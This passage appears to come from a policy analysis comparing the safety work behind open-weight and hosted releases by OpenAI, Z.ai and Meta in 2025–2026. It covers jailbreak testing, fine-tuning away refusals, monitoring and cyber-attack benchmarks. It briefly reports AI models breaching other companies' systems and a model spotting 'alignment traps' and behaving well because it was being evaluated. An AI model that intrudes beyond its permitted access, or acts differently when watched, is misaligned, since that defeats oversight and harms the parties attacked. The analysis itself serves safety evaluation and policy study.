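The review was also limited in scope. METR examined a method, and did not try to assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. One example it gives is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its account. It says that OpenAI's only substantial change was to remove a reference to differences between the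 draft paper and the published one, and that its conclusions stayed the same.

### The safety work on GPT-5

OpenAI reported much more testing for its flagship. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. Nineteen people with biology doctorates spent ten days and about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks, and reported 46. OpenAI judged that only three of these produced information practically useful for making a biological weapon, and says its filters would have blocked all three. Microsoft's own team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks testing the model, and used software to generate almost a million hostile conversations. American and British government institutes also tested it.

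METR worked on both releases but examined GPT-5 more closely. It reviewed a draft and some records for gpt-oss, whereas it spent three weeks evaluating whether GPT-5 itself could act dangerously on its own. For that evaluation, METR had access to some of the model's reasoning and to background information from OpenAI.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 safeguards that it can't attach to downloaded weights. One program detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a second, slower model checks whether the answer is safe to show. This system covers all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning model and its smaller version. OpenAI also uses staff and automated systems to find users who are trying to make biological weapons. It bans them and, in extreme cases, may report them to the police. It was also setting up a scheme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

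| Safety work | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes |
| Test version without refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Extra training to maximise biology and hacking skills | Yes | None reported |
| Biology comparison with rival open models | Yes | None reported |
| Outside attempts to misuse the model | SecureBio; no total hours given | Over 400 people, over 5,000 hours |
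| Government testing | None reported | US and UK institutes |
| Filters on live traffic | Left to whoever runs the model | Yes, for the main reasoning models |
| Account bans | Not possible for downloaded copies | Yes |

OpenAI also made a version of GPT-5 without refusals for testing (second row), as it had for other paid models, so that part of the worst-case test was not specific to the open release. The parts that were specific to it were the further training in dangerous skills, the comparison with other open models, and the outside review of the method.

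Some of the extra safety work on GPT-5 reflects what the two products do. GPT-5 accepts images, browses the web and connects to people's email, which all give attackers more ways in, while gpt-oss handles only text and comes without those connections. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for flattery and was working on how it responds to people in distress, because these matter more in an app with a vast audience than in a model that programmers download.

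OpenAI could also launch GPT-5 with a known weakness because it expected to fix it later, an option it did not have with gpt-oss. Both gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI released the models anyway, and noted that developers could train them further to resist attacks. One of the GPT-5 models had got worse at a similar test, and OpenAI promised a fix. Before launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had also found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published its report on the model.

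### Why GPT-5 counted as High and gpt-oss did not

OpenAI built most of GPT-5's biological safeguards because it treated the model as High capability in that domain. It had no definite proof that GPT-5 could help a novice do serious harm, and described the classification as a precaution, mainly to prepare for later, stronger versions. Two days earlier, it had classed gpt-oss as below High, even at its most dangerous.

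The test scores alone do not explain the difference. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3 in biology, and the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. There were other reasons to rank GPT-5 higher. SecureBio judged the altered gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall, and GPT-5 scored highest on OpenAI's new laboratory test, although by only one point. Still, the models were close enough that the label depended on judgement, and OpenAI has not published the criteria.

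The High label also had very different consequences for the two models. OpenAI had already built filters and a system of bans for ChatGPT agent, a paid product that it had treated as High in July, so being cautious about GPT-5 took fairly little extra work. Equal caution about gpt-oss would have required safeguards that still work after users download the model. Almost no good ones exist, so OpenAI might have had to cancel the release. A developer therefore has more reason to want a low classification for an open model than for a hosted one. This does not mean that OpenAI distorted the result, but unpublished thresholds make it hard to show that the incentive had no influence.

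### Which model cost more

Before release, OpenAI may have spent similar amounts of money on the worst-case test of gpt-oss and on the 5,000 hours of outside testing of GPT-5. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, the outside testing would have cost half a million dollars. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour for one H100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss, the same sum would rent 250,000 chip-hours, and training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million. So if the fine-tuning experiments used more than about an eighth of the computing that went into training the model, they cost more than the outside testing. The million-dollar budget that the researchers assumed for a hypothetical attacker doesn't show what OpenAI spent.

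At the same prices, the computing for the gpt-oss-120b training run would have cost about 4.2 million dollars. If the experiments cost 1 million dollars, they would have added almost a quarter to that. But Goldman reports that Altman described the models as the result of "billions of dollars of research", and 1 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. Whether OpenAI spent a large or a small share on the safety of gpt-oss therefore depends on which total is used.

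OpenAI also used work it had already paid for on both models. For gpt-oss, it reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related training data, and it said at launch that it had fine-tuned the gpt-oss models by a process similar to o4-mini's. For GPT-5, it reused the monitoring models from ChatGPT agent and did not test them again. Some of the spending on gpt-oss was probably a first-time cost. Altman wrote in July that "this is new for us", and having worked out how to run a worst-case test, OpenAI could run another for less.

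OpenAI probably spent more in total on safety for GPT-5 than for gpt-oss, even if gpt-oss had cost more by launch day, because GPT-5 needs continued monitoring. If screening its traffic and reviewing suspicious accounts cost only $10,000 a day, the total would be $3.65 million a year, and the true figure for such a popular product is probably much higher. OpenAI uses these systems for several models, so only part of that cost should count toward GPT-5, but it is hard to find any similar continuing cost for gpt-oss.

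The delay is good evidence that the permanence of an open-weight release made a difference. OpenAI gave that reason before it knew the results, repeated it in the model card, and published a study of this danger. The new tests and repeated runs would have taken time. But OpenAI may also have used the three weeks for other things, such as finishing the software or coordinating with the launch of GPT-5. Paid models can also be delayed for safety. OpenAI held back its paid GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026).

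### No clear successor by late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have released a more capable open-weight language model since gpt-oss, though the evidence for this is thin. In about spring 2026, someone asked for a new gpt-oss based on GPT-5.5 in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. OpenAI lists several new paid models among its releases between late September and early November 2026, but no open one.

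Meanwhile, OpenAI's flagships have become far more capable. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High, according to Wu (2026) in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. OpenAI says that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and tighter limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities, but it could not enforce either measure on a downloaded copy.

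A new gpt-oss could be much weaker than Astra and still fail the test that the first one passed. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for particular tasks. If OpenAI has held back a successor for that reason, it has given up a release for safety, which no testing budget would show. It may equally have decided that another free model was not worth the effort, and it has given no public explanation that settles which reason applies.

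## Z.ai's GLM-5.3: paid access first, weights two weeks later

OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 were different models with different abilities, which makes the safety work on them hard to compare. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, provided a cleaner comparison in 2026. It began selling access to its new flagship, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and published the same model's weights on August 28. The model's abilities barely changed between those dates, so anything extra Z.ai did in the meantime is a good guide to what it thought an open release needed beyond what a hosted one did.

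The comparison has two flaws. Z.ai said it would strengthen the model's safeguards during the delay, so the published weights may differ slightly from those it first served to customers. GLM-5.3 is also the company's leading product, so Z.ai had more revenue at stake than most developers have in an open model. Still, Z.ai did hold back the weights on safety grounds, but the delay cost the company little, and there is not much public evidence that it made the downloaded model safer.

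### Better at hacking than planned

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its June release, GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In the *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai writes that as it did more of this training, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a plausible explanation for the surprise: Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws, and got one that had also become much better at exploiting them.

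Z.ai's published figures fit this account. The table also includes Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress in attacking hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
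| ExploitGym: attacks built within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 scored only 7 points higher than its predecessor at finding flaws, but its score more than doubled on ExploitBench and more than tripled on ExploitGym, which both test building working attacks. The largest gains came in the more worrying skill, because an attacker with a working attack is much closer to doing damage than one with only a list of bugs. Security teams also build working attacks, to prove that a flaw matters.

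### Partners, subscribers and the public

Z.ai described its plan as a staged release. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, other users would then get access, and the weights would come last.

Paying customers didn't have to wait for the partners to finish. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported the same, and said that access through the programming interface would follow soon. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

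So Z.ai was willing to sell restricted access to the model while it was still being tested, but not to release the weights. One would expect this if the company took seriously the fact that released weights can't be recalled.

However, a short gap between selling a model and publishing its weights was already normal. GLM-5.2 reached subscribers on June 13, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) dates the release of its weights to June 16, three days later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights within 11 days, by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

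Even without safety concerns, Z.ai might therefore have taken 3 to 11 days to release GLM-5.3's weights, so safety could account for 3 to 11 of the 14 days. The higher figure is more likely, because Z.ai's own previous model is the better guide.

Open weights had trailed paid access before, but Z.ai gave a new reason for the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay open weights before. Concordia later wrote a set of safety recommendations with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a neutral observer, but other Chinese labs could easily have contradicted him if he was wrong.

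### What Z.ai did with the time

At launch, Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai later said in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it published the weights once "safety evaluations and release preparations were complete", so it presumably spent some of the time on ordinary preparation.

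Z.ai does not appear to have published what the partners tested, what they found or what it changed as a result. The *GLM-5.3* model card covers other topics thoroughly, including which websites the model could reach during the hacking benchmarks and how Z.ai kept it from cheating. But it contains no safety-test results, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests or what happens if an attacker fine-tunes it. OpenAI reported both for gpt-oss. Z.ai may have run such tests privately.

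Before the evaluation was over, Z.ai also announced how long the delay would be, and it kept to that schedule. OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss without giving a new date. Setting a fixed date suggests that Z.ai did not expect a bad result, though it could have extended the delay if the partners had found something alarming.

Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.ai said it had added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training was included in the released weights.

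The trusted-access programme also applied only to the hosted service. Z.ai has not said that it removed any skills from the public version. Unless it did, the restriction lasted only until August 28 for anyone with enough hardware to run the model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed or used the published model.

Hardware is an obstacle, at least for individuals. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte each, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But an attacker can rent machines or use a copy that someone else is hosting.

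Z.ai also made a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, and apparently published its weights first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the Flash weights as released while the full model's were still due. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking skill, releasing it early would have defeated part of the purpose of the delay. The main model card gives no scores for Flash.

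### Whether two weeks could change much

In two weeks, a developer can run existing tests, have a few experts look for problems and add some refusal training, but it can't retrain the model from scratch on data without dangerous material, the kind of protection that best survives tampering. Z.ai would have needed a new base model for that, and the old one was already public as GLM-5.2. Whatever Z.ai decided about GLM-5.3, another well-funded group could in principle have taken GLM-5.2 and given it similar practice at hacking.

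Other organisations have needed longer than two weeks. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out. Its findings on GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after that model's weights. CAISI may have spent some of that time on other work or on writing up. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, a much weaker model, by 18 to 22 days for safety reasons.

The two-week delay may have been more useful to defenders. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and Axios reports that the company offered free scans to maintainers of open-source software. If maintainers fix a flaw and their users install the fix, an attacker with the downloaded model can no longer exploit it. But Z.ai's figures are for flaws found, not fixed, and two weeks is a short time for volunteers to repair widely used software.

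Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It released the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, a comparable model, GLM-5.3, became available to everyone about five months later.

### What outsiders found

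Outside testers broadly agreed with Z.ai about how capable the model was. On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks. It estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

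Anthropic's tests point to a similar gap. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These close results are consistent with GLM-5.3 being some months behind, because Anthropic had since produced the stronger Mythos 5. In an evaluation published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

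On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak and failed in most of their simulated tests, while those on Anthropic's Claude models held. The researchers all work with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own strongest hacking model closed, so Anthropic benefits if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous.

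Irregular, a security research company, came to a similar view from different tests. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

It's unclear whether Z.ai's added refusal training had any effect. GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 later refused none of Irregular's tasks. The two sets of tasks were different, so the results can't measure a change, but they show no sign of improvement. In fairness, Z.ai wanted the model to keep helping with authorised security testing, and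 a simulated attack can look a lot like that.

Z.ai also had a reason not to make the model refuse too much. When one of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because leading American models had refused to help. Weak refusals may therefore reflect a choice about who the product is for, not just a reluctance to spend money on safety.

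Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on Irregular's findings. At launch, it argued that if attackers can study open software, defenders need open tools too.

By October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This is only mildly reassuring because the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and outsiders can't inspect the logs of a copy that an attacker runs privately.

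### What the delay cost Z.ai

In the two weeks before it released the weights, Z.ai charged between $18 and $168 a month for coding subscriptions that included GLM-5.3. Other companies couldn't offer the model without the weights, so Z.ai was its only seller. For every 10,000 people who bought a month of the cheapest plan rather than wait, Z.ai would have earned $180,000.

Z.ai seems to have been thinking about competition from other hosts. GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, but noze reports that Z.ai added one condition, aimed at businesses that sell access to the model as a service. Concern about those businesses would have given Z.ai a commercial reason to delay the weights, whether or not it was also worried about hackers.

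The delay had some drawbacks for Z.ai. Developers who wanted to run a leading open model themselves had a good alternative in Kimi K3, which had the same overall score as GLM-5.3 on an index of benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai also had to pay for the evaluation, and it has not disclosed how much it spent.

On the other hand, Z.ai stood to benefit from showing caution publicly in August 2026. The Trump administration appeared to be considering how to regulate open models, and on August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the GLM-5.3 launch when he warned about open models with strong hacking skills. Z.ai's stated reason for the delay may still be true, but the company gave up little by waiting two weeks, so the delay is weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

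### The recommendations Z.ai published in November

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends what developers of open models at or near the frontier should do before training, before release and afterwards. Its main proposal about spending is, in effect, that developers should become cautious at a lower level of ability with an open model than with a hosted one.

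One reason is that a hosted service absorbs some of the risk. Suppose a hosted model is capable of helping with 100 harmful projects a month, and the developer's filters and account bans stop 90 of them. It then helps with 10. An open model that is capable of helping with only 30, with nobody to stop any of them, does three times as much harm even though it is much less able. (These numbers are invented.)

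Another reason is that publishing the weights gives every kind of attacker access at once. Concordia and Z.ai describe a range from ordinary users, who rely on jailbreaks that others have published, to organisations with resources like the developer's. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and republish the altered model.

They also recommend testing hosted and open models differently. A developer can test a hosted model as customers will use it, with the filters and refusal training in place, but should judge an open model by how it performs after worst-case fine-tuning. The same model could then fall above or below a danger threshold, depending on how the developer planned to release it.

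Concordia and Z.ai do not think open models must always face a lower limit. Defenders can use them too, and volunteers may find and report problems, so a society that becomes better at handling attacks could accept more capable releases. But Concordia and Z.ai propose no numerical limits and ask developers to make an overall judgement. That is understandable given how little anyone can measure, but a developer could follow the advice and still release almost anything.

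Concordia and Z.ai recommend a simplified evaluation and industry self-regulation for open models well below the frontier, because the marginal risk is small. If existing free models already help with 28 of the 30 projects in the invented example, the new one adds only 2, and a long evaluation would prevent little harm. Small developers might not release useful models if they had to pay for the same tests as the leading companies.

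This is sensible as long as the developer compares its model with the models attackers can use. Concordia and Z.ai sort models by how close they are to the best closed ones, and GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. But most attackers could not access Mythos 5, whereas they could download Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. A model can trail the best closed models and still give attackers a lot they did not have before. The recommendations also don't specify how far behind counts as "well below".

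Concordia and Z.ai cite GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release. They also call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, but Z.ai has not reported doing this for GLM-5.3. They further recommend testing again whenever post-training methods change. GLM-5.3 supports this recommendation, since its ability to build attacks more than doubled without any change to the base model.

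Z.ai helped write these recommendations about three months after it released GLM-5.3, so that release did not violate them, but they would be a fair standard for its next open flagship. If Z.ai follows them, it will do more safety work before publishing a frontier model's weights than it would before only hosting the same model, and it will report enough of that work for outsiders to check.

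## Meta's Muse Spark Open: extra safety training before the weights were released

Unlike Z.ai, which published much the same model it had been selling, Meta made a separate version for people to download. On October 15, 2026, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a variant of a paid model it had launched in August. Meta gave this variant extra safety training and said it did so because the weights would be open. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer adding safety work for an open release. But Meta has said little about what the training involved, and it says it also delayed a closed product, an AI agent, for several months for safety reasons.

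### From Llama to Muse

When Meta published its Llama 2 models in July 2023, it held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it enough (that is, to test it with simulated attacks). Meta probably had limited testing capacity for a free product and did not want to publish weights it had not tested enough. It is less likely that Meta thought this version was too dangerous, since it published one twice as large.

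In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models suited the company because it did not make its money by selling access to AI. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes him as saying that releasing Llama "doesn’t undercut our revenue". Time reported that he also thought openness would make the world "more prosperous and safer". Critics in AI safety warned that it had already led to harms such as deepfakes.

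By July 2025 he was more guarded, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta also had more to lose commercially by giving its best models away, because the month before it had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and reorganised its AI work into a new laboratory. It's hard to tell how much each consideration mattered.

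The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Meta later began selling outside developers access to the next version, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. This weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, because selling access to models was now part of Meta's business. The argument still partly holds, since Meta still earns most of its money from advertising and, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, can use that income to subsidise its models.

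Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on August 5, again with closed weights. Five days later, it promised to open a version of the model. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, thinks such a quick reversal looks more like a reaction than a planned strategy. On the day of the promise, Meta also published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good personal computer. Its licence has none of Llama's restrictions on use.

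Zuckerberg also published a 14-page letter that day in which he called a balance of power the foundation of safety. On this view, publishing a model makes the world safer by preventing any one company from controlling too much. If he is right, an open release could be worthwhile even if it helps some criminals, but Meta would still have reason to make the model refuse their requests.

### What Meta added

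Muse Spark Open builds on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta announced as a coding-focused update to version 1.1 (quoted in Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). In *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post on the website of the machine-learning software PyTorch, Meta's engineers write that further safety post-training made the open version more robust against misuse when it runs "without system guardrails". On Meta's own service, such guardrails can include filters, which a downloaded copy does not have.

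An open-weight model might need more safety training because people can run it without the hosted service's filters. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model is trained to refuse 90 percent of dangerous requests and that separate filters catch 90 percent of the rest. The hosted service then answers 1 dangerous request in 100, while the same model on a private computer without the filters answers 10 in 100. To match the hosted service, the open version would have to refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests without filters.

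In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but did not explain which requests it had trained the model to refuse, or how much computing power and staff time the work took. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. The announcement does not compare Muse Spark Open with version 1.2 when both run without filters. That comparison would be the most useful figure because it would show what the extra training achieved.

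Meta also did not claim in the announcement that the safeguards would survive further training. On release day it added the model to TorchTitan, a free tool for fine-tuning large models, so that developers could adapt it. Being able to adapt a model is a large part of why people want open weights, but it also helps attackers train away the refusals. Safety training added to a finished model has usually been easy to undo this way, though filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up much better.

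The extra training is therefore probably most useful against people who download the model and use it unmodified, or who find a company that hosts it with weak filters. That could be a large group, because seven hosting companies offered Muse Spark Open from the first day and Meta says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

### The rules for release

In April 2026 Meta said that its written standards applied equally to open models, closed models and models available through a controlled interface. It said it would test each model before and after adding safeguards, and release it only if it met the standards. An open model has to meet those standards without filters, which is harder, so the policy could still lead Meta to do more safety training for an open model.

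Meta's findings about the closed version make it harder to see how the open one passed. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the April model had probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological dangers before Meta added safeguards. It released the model because it had added several layers of protection. Muse Spark Open is a later model from the same line and is unlikely to know much less biology. An attacker with the weights could return it roughly to its state before the safeguards.

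Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the later model, or found in newer tests that the model was less useful to an attacker than Meta had feared. It may also have decided that releasing the weights would add little risk because attackers could already download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

An earlier version of Meta's rules seems to have allowed for that last argument. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the 2025 rules to mean that Meta would not release the weights of a dangerous model, though it might still offer hosted access. But the rules measured danger against what people could already get, including other AI models, so Meta could release its own model if an equally dangerous one was already available.

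Meta has used several names for its rules, which makes them harder to follow. It replaced the 2025 rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and judged the April model under that framework. It judged Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and said the model met the thresholds for release. It did not state the thresholds in the announcement or explain how it had treated the risk that someone would remove the safeguards.

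Zuckerberg had also promised in August that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether Meta met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Patience calls this a meaningful concession for a founder-controlled company. Muse Spark Open was an early chance to use the new arrangement, but Meta did not mention the board when it announced the model.

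### How the closed versions compare

Meta does not appear to have published a separate safety report for Muse Spark 1.2, so the nearest comparison is with its reports on earlier closed versions.

| | Earlier closed versions of Muse Spark | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Reports on the April model, on a version called Contemplating and on 1.1 | Model card at release, with a full report promised |
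| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Probably "high" for the April model | Not stated in the announcement |
| Protection | Several layers around and inside the model | Extra safety training; other layers are up to whoever runs it |
| Outside testing | Apollo Research tested the April model | No outside tester named in the announcement |
| Meta's conclusion | Safeguards adequate for release | Thresholds for release met |

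Of these, Contemplating is the most useful for judging what the open release added. In June 2026, Meta concluded in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that Muse Spark's existing safeguards were also adequate for the new version, though it still had to test that version. Meta could not rely on all of those safeguards for Muse Spark Open, so it gave the model extra safety training.

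The closed model seems to have had more outside testing than the open one. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, examined it. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's staff also tested it with PropensityBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios developed by researchers at the university and Scale AI. Meta ran that test itself, so it was not an outside test, and Scale AI has ties to Meta. But a method that academics helped to design is easier for others to check than a purely internal one.

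The Decoder reported that the April model often identified test scenarios as "alignment traps" and cited being evaluated as a reason to behave honestly. If Muse Spark Open does the same, it may behave worse in ordinary use than it did in Meta's tests.

The older reports are also a poor guide to the open model's hacking ability. Meta used far more computing power for coding practice in version 1.2. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, rose from 76.2 to 82.9 percent, as van Weelie (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Better coding need not make a model much better at attacking software, but Z.ai was surprised by how fast GLM-5.3's hacking skill grew in post-training. Meta would have needed to test the open model again even without extra safety training.

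### Why the weights took ten weeks

Meta released Muse Spark Open 71 days after the closed version it came from, about five times the gap between GLM-5.3's paid launch and the release of its weights. In August, Meta had promised to publish the weights in the "coming weeks" but gave no date. The extra training must have taken some of that time, but none of the 71 days counts as a safety delay because Meta did not say that safety was the reason for the wait.

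Meta also had to adapt the model to chips from several manufacturers, work with Apple to make it run on desktop computers, and arrange for cloud platforms to distribute the weights and for other companies to host the model. Different teams could have done this while safety researchers trained the model, so the extra training may not have delayed the release.

Meta had commercial reasons to wait, too. Version 1.2 was its flagship when it promised to release the model's weights, but it released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 and Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, on October 12. It published the open weights three days later, when customers who wanted Meta's best model still had to pay Meta for it. According to Amplifying's *Muse Code*, Wonder cost $4 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and $20 per million of output, while Spark cost $1.25 and $4.25.

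Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of both security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). If security was the main reason for keeping Wonder closed, Meta could support this by showing that Wonder crosses a danger threshold that Muse Spark Open does not. But Kitson writes that Meta had published no performance data on Wonder by October 21.

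Kitson also contrasts this policy with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that competitors could create danger by keeping their most powerful models secret. The two positions are hard to reconcile, unless Zuckerberg thinks releasing strong models some weeks after the strongest ones is enough.

Patience argues that publishing weights costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend more on selling access. But Meta gives up information about how people use its models. It offers programmers a large discount if they let it train on their work, and Wang said in September that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had accepted. Meta gets none of this data from a copy running on someone else's computer, which gives it another reason to delay an open release or to keep the most useful model for its own service.

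Muse Spark Open's licence also limits commercial use, which protects some of Meta's sales. The restrictions may disqualify the model from the European Union's exemption for open-source models, though it might have been too capable to qualify anyway.

### The delayed agent

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure. An agent carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes the statement but not the original launch date or what Meta tested or changed.

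If "several months" means at least three, Meta delayed the closed agent for longer than the 71 days between Muse Spark 1.2 and its open version. That would be true even of the time spent on safety if all 71 days had gone to it. The comparison is rough because the agent is a product built around a model. Meta may have spent much of the delay deciding what the agent could do without asking its user, or preventing malicious websites from giving it instructions.

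Such problems can justify a long delay. Wang described the planned agents as working around the clock on a person's behalf. If one misreads an instruction or is tricked, it could harm its user, who would then blame Meta. In testing, one of the company's models had already breached another company's systems after a contractor gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

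Zuckerberg had reasons to emphasise the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Zuckerberg was arguing that each company could look after safety by itself, and he used the delayed agent as his example: "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would." OpenAI, by contrast, announced the safety delay of gpt-oss while it was happening, so outsiders could compare the planned date with the actual one.

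Two weeks earlier, Wang had told Axios that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's account, because a company can hold back a product while continuing to develop it. But Wang's remark suggests that the delay interrupted Meta's research less than it might seem.

Safety tests also delayed part of another closed release in September. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, a paid model, it held back the "max reasoning" version until it had done more testing, even though it could have monitored that version and withdrawn it after launch.

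### What each may have cost

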